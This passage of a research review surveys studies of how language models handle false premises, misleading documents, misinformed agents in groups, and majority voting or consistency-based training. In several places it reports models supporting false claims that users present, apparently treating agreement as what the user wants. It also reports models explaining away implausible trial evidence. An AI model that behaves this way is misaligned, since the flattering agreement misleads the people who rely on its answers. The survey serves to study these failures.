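The false premises so far came from experimenters, but people's own questions contain them too. CREPE (Yu et al., 2023) is a dataset of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false presupposition. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, took 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 sound ones from the same forum, then searched five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters for signals that could distinguish the two groups.

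The probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its own answer are often used to measure its confidence, but they were almost no help in detecting false premises. They scored between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as any others. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth, which called nearly every question sound. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations did better, at 0.69 to 0.78. The models' activations therefore contained some information about the false premises that their answers and confidence did not reveal.

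Wagner then told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering it. Without this instruction, the model had explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With it, the model challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, for example by claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions. Wagner concludes that the instruction made the models more likely to object but no better at distinguishing false premises from sound questions.

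An internal classifier could help a model distinguish questions with false premises from sound ones. When Wagner used it to choose which questions Llama would check, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. A model that challenges a false premise must also identify the error correctly. When Llama was told to check everything, its correction matched CREPE's own for 47% of the questions with false premises, according to an automatic comparison.

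Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, might examine premises more carefully than other models. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report supporting the claim, with citations. The models, current as of December 2025, included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

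Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11%, but the reasoning models still left 26 to 42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37 to 70% for the most demanding requests. Some of the improvement probably came simply from disagreeing more often. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy on true claims.

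Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two open-weight models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. It then usually made small errors while gathering support for the claim, which led to a confident wrong conclusion. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants, a tendency that training on human ratings may encourage.

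### How much stronger models object

BullshitBench, a 2026 test by Peter Gostev, consists of 100 nonsensical questions written in real technical vocabulary. It appears on the site of Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and the weakest models 2%. More reasoning often made the results worse. Arena suggests that training models to solve whatever problem they are given leads them to spend the extra reasoning on constructing an answer. The test has no sound questions, however, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges that graded the responses.

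*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, products and books. In one example, a user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalog doesn't record font sizes. Each model was given the user's history and the available items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 58.0% of the faulty premises, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.0%. When these models detected a problem, they usually identified its cause correctly.

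The same Claude model caught 91% of the faulty premises in one test and 58% in the other. A nonsensical question is probably easier to notice than an ordinary request with one missing or contradictory detail, and false premises in real use are more often of the second kind. All three companies have since released new models, which may do better.

A model's resistance to false premises seems to depend more on its training than its size. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) gave sixteen configurations of open-weight models a factual summary of a neighborhood and a false premise that the summary refuted. Resistance to the premise varied more with the model's family and generation than with its size. These models could reject the premise by comparing it with the summary, but a model asked about the bridge without a page has only its parametric knowledge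 to check the premise against.

### The damage to sound questions

Most questions have no false presupposition. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 questions people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 21%, but tests in this field often use a much higher share of questions with false presuppositions.

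The share of questions with false presuppositions matters a lot for a model that objects as freely as Llama did in Wagner's experiment. Out of 1,000 questions, 130 would have false presuppositions. The model would challenge 96 of these, but also 496 of the 870 sound questions, so about five out of six objections would be wrong. Using the internal classifier to select questions would leave 55 justified objections and 122 mistaken ones.

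Wang and colleagues compared simple question answering with a range of methods for catching false presuppositions, on four sets of questions and with models that included Gemini 3 Flash. They scored responses from 1 to 5, separately for questions with false and true presuppositions, and weighted the average scores by the realistic rate:

overall score = 0.13 × (score with false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (score with true presuppositions).

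Simply answering the question scored best overall, although it rarely corrected a false presupposition. Methods that caught more false presuppositions tended to do worse on questions without them.

Many of the methods first list a question's presuppositions and then check each one, and the checking was the weak point. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash correctly listed presuppositions about cancer and asked which were true. Without documents, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Web search did not help; the rates were then 96% and 31%. On simpler presuppositions from a database of facts, Gemini accepted 76% of the true ones when it could search the web. A test containing only false presuppositions would have made it look like an excellent fact-checker in both cases.

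These results are a reason to avoid weak checking, but not all checking. Suppose a model noticed 60% of false presuppositions, about the best rate in *RPCBench*, and challenged only 1% of sound questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would make 78 justified objections and about 9 mistaken ones. That accuracy may be hard to achieve on questions about cancer, which require outside knowledge, whereas the models in *RPCBench* were given the relevant records. The weighted score also counts missed presuppositions and unnecessary corrections on the same scale, although a patient who acts on a false belief about cancer may suffer far more than one who reads a needless correction. Wang and colleagues note that false presuppositions may be more common in medicine and law.

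### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A page that gives the wrong year for a famous bridge conflicts with what the model learned in training. Early studies disagreed about which source models follow. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct names in passages with wrong ones and found that models still gave the answer they had learned about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the 2021 result to crude substitutions, which left passages that did not quite fit the new name.

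*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that such studies also put models in different situations. Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, and gave each model a sentence that contradicted the correct answer. When the sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model first saw its own earlier answer in the conversation, the rates were 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

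After this commitment, models were also less likely to follow the false sentence when its subject was popular. Each time the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that a model would follow the sentence fell by 31 to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 85% of the time for the most obscure third of the subjects and 54% of the time for the best known. Without the commitment, popularity made little difference for the other four models. A model may therefore be able to give the right year for a famous bridge and still repeat the wrong one from a page.

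The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. Models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to rely only on the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Much of the deference in the first condition therefore came from using the document as the source, not from lacking the correct information. Using the document is reasonable when somebody supplies a sentence directly before asking about it.

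Augenstein reports that models are harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that a fact's changeability predicts this resistance better than its popularity does. This is unfortunate, because a recent document is most useful for those facts. Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found no such effect. But that experiment used stable facts, such as a film's director, for which frequent edits do not mean that the fact has changed.

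When the task is only to put data into words, models follow false data almost as closely as true data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested nine open-weight models on turning true, false and fictional data about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, an LLM judge rated faithfulness only 0.05 points lower for false data than for true data. Another LLM judge, which agreed less well with human raters, found a difference three to four times as large. Models occasionally corrected the input, which counts as a faithfulness error. For example, given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

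Models have more difficulty reasoning from a document that mixes real and fictitious names. In *MemoReason* (2026), the accuracy of models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined as the share of real names replaced by fictitious ones rose toward half, then partly recovered when every name was fictitious. A mixed document can contradict what a model learned about the real names, and such conflicts are rare when all the names are fictitious.

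### How far accuracy falls when documents are false

*ClashEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether models follow their stored knowledge or retrieved evidence when the quality of that evidence varies. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,250 questions with altered passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models answered 76 to 79% correctly. In a deliberately extreme test, where the passages stated common misconceptions as fact, Gemini's accuracy was 15.0%.

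Gemini did better with the altered passages than with no passage, presumably because a partly false passage still contains useful information. Without a passage, it answered only 44.7% of the same kind of questions correctly. Gemini had generated the alterations, which may explain why they misled it more than they misled the Claude models.

Gemini's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 73.5% when it was instructed to use the passage except where the passage conflicted with established facts. It rose to 78.1% with a longer procedure in which the model gives the passage's answer and its own, identifies the premise on which they differ, and then decides between them. This helps only when the model has relevant knowledge. If the question is about an obscure bridge, for example, the model has no answer of its own to compare with the passage's.

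*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six models on questions about invented worlds, so they couldn't rely on stored knowledge. The models searched thousands of articles for the answers and had ample opportunity to keep looking. GPT-5 was right 65.1% of the time with ordinary search results, but 18.2% of the time when one false article appeared at the top of the first results, even though the true articles were still available. True claims appeared in several independent articles, while the false one typically appeared in one, so comparing sources would often have exposed it. The models rarely searched further when they found conflicting evidence, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

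Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, asked nine models to compare treatments using reports from clinical trials. In some versions the supposed treatment was a toxic substance or an everyday object such as a bowling ball. The models often expressed uncertainty about such treatments when they had no reports, but when given the reports they answered much as they did for real medicines. A prompt that urged skepticism helped little, raising the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 points for every model.

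The questions were about what followed "given these studies", so an answer about what the studies report is literally correct. A doctor would still say that something must be wrong with a trial that found benefits from heroin. Some models' reasoning did identify a treatment as implausible, but it usually explained the problem away. In one case, it reinterpreted a SIM card as some kind of flat material that the body might absorb.

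### One misinformed agent among several

A false statement can also spread through a group of AI agents that are all trying to help. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) cites a digital forensics experiment by Trivedi (2026). Models received an examiner's interpretation of file timestamps that rested on an unsupported premise about Windows 10. They had the knowledge to object, but most confirmed the interpretation.

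Becker and colleagues tested three open-weight models on common-sense problems, factual questions and moral judgments. A relevant false passage reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant or empty passages of similar length usually reduced it by at most 6 points, so most of the drop came from the false content rather than the added length.

The researchers then had three agents discuss each question and gave a false passage to none, one, two or all of them. They compared each discussion with a majority vote among three independent answers, the same number of which were produced with the passage. This comparison matters because a group with one misinformed member can look robust only because the other two outnumber it.

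With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the vote. On moral judgments it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the agents voted at the end. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion often helped, by up to 24 points when the agents voted and 29 when they had to reach a consensus. But Llama-3.3 gained in only some of these cases. These experiments used the passages that had proved most misleading, so average passages would probably have smaller effects.

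An uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt a colleague's conflicting answer when that colleague was misinformed than when it was also uninformed. But a misinformed agent disagreed with a given colleague in 50 to 93% of cases, compared with 7 to 39% for an uninformed one, so it had many more chances to change someone's mind.

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents voted and up to 28 when they decided by consensus. When the information was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting.

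## Repeated sampling and majority votes

A developer who can't look up when the bridge opened can ask the model ten times and compare the answers. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while semantic entropy uses how much the answers differ in meaning to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Some developers also reward the model in training for giving the majority answer.

### The two methods

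Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2023, under the name self-consistency. It works as follows:

1. Send the model the same question N times. Sample with some randomness, and let the model reason before it answers.
2. Take the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
3. Count equivalent answers together, such as "1936" and "in 1936".
4. Return the answer with the highest count, even if it falls short of half.

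Semantic entropy comes from work by Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in 2023 and 2024. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, describe a version that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers usually belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model can judge.
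3. Let p be a group's share of the samples, and compute H = −Σ p log p over the groups.
4. Treat an answer with a high H as a probable error.

Suppose ten samples about the bridge give 1936 five times, 1932 three times and 1934 twice. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten samples say 1932, there is one group with p = 1, and H is 0, the best possible score. A developer who accepts answers below 0.5 nats would reject the correct majority answer in the first case and accept the wrong one in the second.

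### What more samples reveal

For a given question, a model gives each possible answer with a fixed probability. As the number of samples grows, the shares of the vote approach those probabilities, and the winner is almost always the model's most probable answer. The right answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered, as with the eleven possible opening years. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

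As with Condorcet's juries, voting lowers accuracy when the most probable answer is wrong. This may not appear in a test's average accuracy. Suppose that each sample is right 60% of the time on half of a test's yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy would be 50% with or without voting.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. The claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* that accuracy improves steadily with more samples is therefore too optimistic, at least for individual questions. Both models are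 small and the questions are very hard for them. With stronger models, voting would lower accuracy on fewer questions.

Samples can be independent of one another and still repeat the same mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely a model was to give each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement found when the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people using their own prompts, which may account for the remaining agreement.

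In terms of the jury theorem, the model and the question are circumstances that all the voters share, and they can be misleading.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model makes every time. They recorded each model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable token, and drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error. For example, one model named aluminum as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the correct answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found web pages containing the same mistake.

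They measured how well various methods detected errors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score below that means the method tends to give right answers higher error scores than wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its scores on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

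This drop is partly due to how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors on which the samples agreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples. But methods that don't compare samples also did worse. For the same model and questions, scores fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for the average probability of the answer's tokens, and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize errors from a model's internal states.

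The number of such errors doesn't depend on the choice of detector. The table shows Tan and colleagues' counts for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
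| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Larger models made far fewer errors overall, but the largest made more self-consistent errors than the smallest. The number of self-consistent errors peaked at 7 or 8 billion parameters in both model families, while their share of all errors rose with each increase in model size. A larger model's remaining mistakes are therefore harder to find by sampling.

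Other studies tested agreement without first selecting unanimous errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, and the method scored 0.58. Wrong answers had somewhat higher entropy than right ones on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Among these, agreement between samples scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, barely better than guessing. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) likewise concludes that detection methods measure consistency rather than correctness.

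A larger commercial model showed the same problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate course collected 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was positively but weakly related to correctness for every model. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent than GPT-4.1 but slightly more accurate.

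Some of this agreement was about an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer for only 35% of them, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The sample is small, but developers who use majority votes on multiple-choice answers can easily repeat the test.

### Reading a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues improved detection by giving the first model's answer to a second model. They did not ask the second model for its opinion. They trained a probe on its internal states as it processed the question and answer, and combined the result with a probe of the first model:

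error score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the second model),

where they chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, on separate validation data.

Adding Qwen2.5-14B as a second model raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it from 0.87 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B's on TriviaQA. Second models from another family helped more than those of similar size from the same family, and larger ones helped more than smaller ones.

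The second model adds information from its own training, and the probes also learn from examples labeled as right or wrong. Part of the gain may come from a large model's better knowledge of trivia. But Llama 3.2 3B raised the SciQ score of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, from 0.825 to 0.845.

### Five models and five voting rules

It is simpler to let several models vote. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on yes-or-no and true-or-false questions. They drew 25 samples per model for each question and temperature (the setting that controls randomness), and also pooled all 125 votes. They compared five rules:

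- choose the most common answer;
- choose the answer with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects the answer to be;
- choose the answer that is more popular than the models predicted.

The last rule, known as "surprisingly popular", comes from research on human crowds. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predict that 92% will. The rule then chooses "no", because 20% gave that answer and only 8% were expected to. This is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works when a minority knows the answer and also expects most people to get it wrong.

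None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. On 100 factual questions from BoolQ, GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for single samples. For three of the other four models, voting changed accuracy by about 0.1 points or less. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training, all the rules performed at about chance. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time.

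The results on common-sense questions are hard to accept at face value. GPT-OSS-120B's single samples were right 65% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 41% of the time. When the majority of 25 votes is wrong, at most 12 votes can be right, so both figures can hold only if the vote was nearly even on almost every question the majority got wrong. Yet only 1.5% of the majority answers on this test changed between the two temperatures, which would be surprising if so many votes were close. The two accuracies may not have been measured the same way.

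Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are all the same, so they can't scatter. In that respect, such questions are the least favorable setting for voting, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favorable. The researchers also attribute the success of voting in mathematics to programs that can filter out wrong answers, but PaLM's gain on GSM8K required only a count of the answers. Their experiments are good evidence against relying on votes for hard yes-or-no questions, but weaker evidence about questions with many possible answers.

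They also tested for correlation on questions with no right answer. They gave models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa already accounts for models favoring the same letter, so the models must have responded to the strings themselves in similar ways. Shared facts can't explain that, but the test doesn't show how much such habits contribute to errors on real questions.

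### How often two models make the same mistake

Tan and colleagues report that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models, with a maximum overlap of 28.7%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that when several models get a question wrong in MATH, a set of competition problems, they give the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The two percentages have different denominators, as the table shows.

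| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a shared mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 952 SciQ questions on which Qwen2.5-7B makes a self-consistent error | Qwen2.5-14B makes the same self-consistent error | 28.7% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | MATH questions that several models get wrong | The models converge on the same wrong answer | 53% |
| Ding | GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model get wrong | Both choose the same wrong option | 50–71% |

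Tan and colleagues calculate their percentage from all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including many questions that the second model may get right. The other two studies include only questions that the models get wrong. Suppose that one model makes 1,000 self-consistent errors, and a second model is also wrong on 540 of those questions. If the second model gives the same wrong answer to 53% of the 540, the two models share 286 errors, or 28.6% of the 1,000. The 540 is invented, and the studies used different questions and models, but the example shows that the percentages don't conflict. Tan and colleagues also require the second model to repeat the mistake in every sample, which lowers their figure further.

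Both results are evidence of correlated errors. MATH problems have so many possible wrong answers that two models would seldom choose the same one by chance. Chance agreement is more likely on Ding's four-option questions, but the expected rate was only 27 to 38%. Ding's figures are rough because each pair of models was compared on just 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could be chance. Zhang and colleagues cite a much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, which covered more than 350 models and found that pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

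A developer deciding whether to trust an answer doesn't know whether both models are wrong, so Tan and colleagues' figure is closer to what they need. They must compare it with how often the second model repeats the first model's right answers. If that happened 80% of the time, agreement would multiply the odds that the first model is right by 0.80 / 0.287, or about 2.8, and raise an even chance to 74%. Another unanimous set of samples from the first model would leave the odds almost unchanged, just as more witnesses add little when they all rely on one source.

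### Where voting works

Voting improves accuracy when the right answer is the most common one but a single sample often misses it. This is often true of mathematics problems, because a slip in one step can lead to many different wrong numbers. Till and colleagues found gains from voting across models, too. They tested 15 models from four families on 11 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions, with about 40 samples per question. Of 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% were more accurate than a vote among the same number of samples from their best member.

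The average improvement over the best member was only 1.3%, and the 586 teams reused the same few models, so their successes are not independent. Till and colleagues also warn that a team can outvote the one member that knows a specialized subject. Their results are still better than those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, perhaps because Till and colleagues used questions that usually had several possible wrong answers and chose teams of evenly matched models.

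*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that reasoning changes the conditions for voting by making a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and drew eight samples for each problem in five tests. For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples agree. For example, if five samples are wrong and four of them give the same answer, the probability is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. Reasoning raised the average probability in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

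When wrong answers agree with each other more often, a right answer is less likely to win the vote with a minority of the samples. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the MATH problems, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100% for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a problem that a model mostly got right.

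Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with stronger signs of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test did significantly better than a plain count.

A developer who has already decided to use a majority vote can also save money by stopping early when the samples agree. In a simulation with Ding's data, stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus reduced their average number from 50 to about 20, with no loss of accuracy. But agreement isn't a reliable sign of truth, so it doesn't make the answer safe to accept.

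### When the prompt is wrong

A user might ask why the bridge opened in 1932, which is the wrong year. If five of ten sampled answers mention the crowded ferry, three mention trade and two mention jobs, the entropy is 1.03 nats. If all ten mention the ferry, the entropy is 0. In both cases every sample may accept 1932, because the vote is about the reason for the opening. The false date affects the count only if some samples reject it.

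The closest evidence on how misleading context affects repeated samples comes from tests with false documents. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, drew 15 answers per question from three open-weight models, with a correct passage, a misleading one or none. The share of right answers was often close to 100% with correct passages and often close to zero with misleading ones. With misleading passages, a majority vote would therefore usually have returned a wrong answer with near-unanimous support. When a misleading passage made the models wrong on questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, a measure of uncertainty based on their token scores also fell.

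The prompt required the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources, which explains some of this deference. But a user who takes the agreement as confirmation can still be misled. Comparing answers based on different passages may also fail if the rule is to keep the most confident one. In an example from *LODESTAR* (2026), the model was most certain of its wording when it was given a misleading passage, so this rule kept the wrong answer.

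By contrast, the older *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) found that uncertainty across sampled answers predicted errors well on questions with false premises, with a correlation above 0.9 for a 13-billion-parameter model. Its measure treated correct and incorrect answers as separate groups, so it would show uncertainty whenever some samples rejected the premise and others accepted it. A model's samples might well split this way if it has partly learned the right year, but not if it has no other information about the bridge.

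## Training a model on its own consistency

Majority votes and semantic entropy don't change the model. Developers can also train on consistency, which is appealing when questions have no labels or people can't judge the answers. Contrast-consistent search trains a small classifier on a model's internal states, internal coherence maximization searches for labels that predict one another, and test-time reinforcement learning rewards the model's most common answer. All three have raised accuracy on standard tests without being given correct labels, but they can also converge on something other than truth.

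### A direction that separates yes from no

A model may have learned that the bridge opened in 1936 and still write 1932, because it imitates what people write. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to bypass the written answer with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works as follows:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
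2. Record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise the clearest difference between the two versions would be the last word.
4. Train a probe that turns each adjusted state into the probability that the version is true. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Its weights define a direction in the space of internal states.

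Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²,

averaged over all questions. The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by giving everything a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes that. It is zero only when one of the two versions has probability 0.

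Suppose the question is whether the bridge opened in 1932, and the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both, the loss would be 0 + 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias toward one of the two options. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers.

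### Other features with the same loss

If the probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss is again 0.05. CCS therefore doesn't determine which side of the direction means true. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on each test set and reported the better result. A probe could also swap the two probabilities for only some questions without changing the loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that tracks that feature can achieve zero loss. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the others, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. Whether training finds them depends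 on which features are prominent in the model's internal states.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes were supposed to classify reviews as positive or negative, but their accuracy fell to chance. Many of them instead classified the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

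In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, on classifying texts by topic, Alice gave no opinion about the text, but earlier examples in the prompt showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers for companies, although they classified other topics well.

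Probes trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments, so the internal states contained the right answers. Without labels, nothing in the training favored those answers over Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice used, which would still be agreement with the context.

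The consistency loss may not contribute much to CCS's successes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, without using a consistency loss. Burns and colleagues found it almost as accurate as CCS when they applied it to the differences between "Yes" and "No" states, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods usually made the same predictions.

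Adding more consistency rules might exclude the bananas, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it would exclude Alice. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different people believe, and one person's beliefs can satisfy the same rules as the truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). It uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The task is to label a set of claims as true or false. ICM gives each complete set of labels the score

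U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled claims) − number of contradictions,

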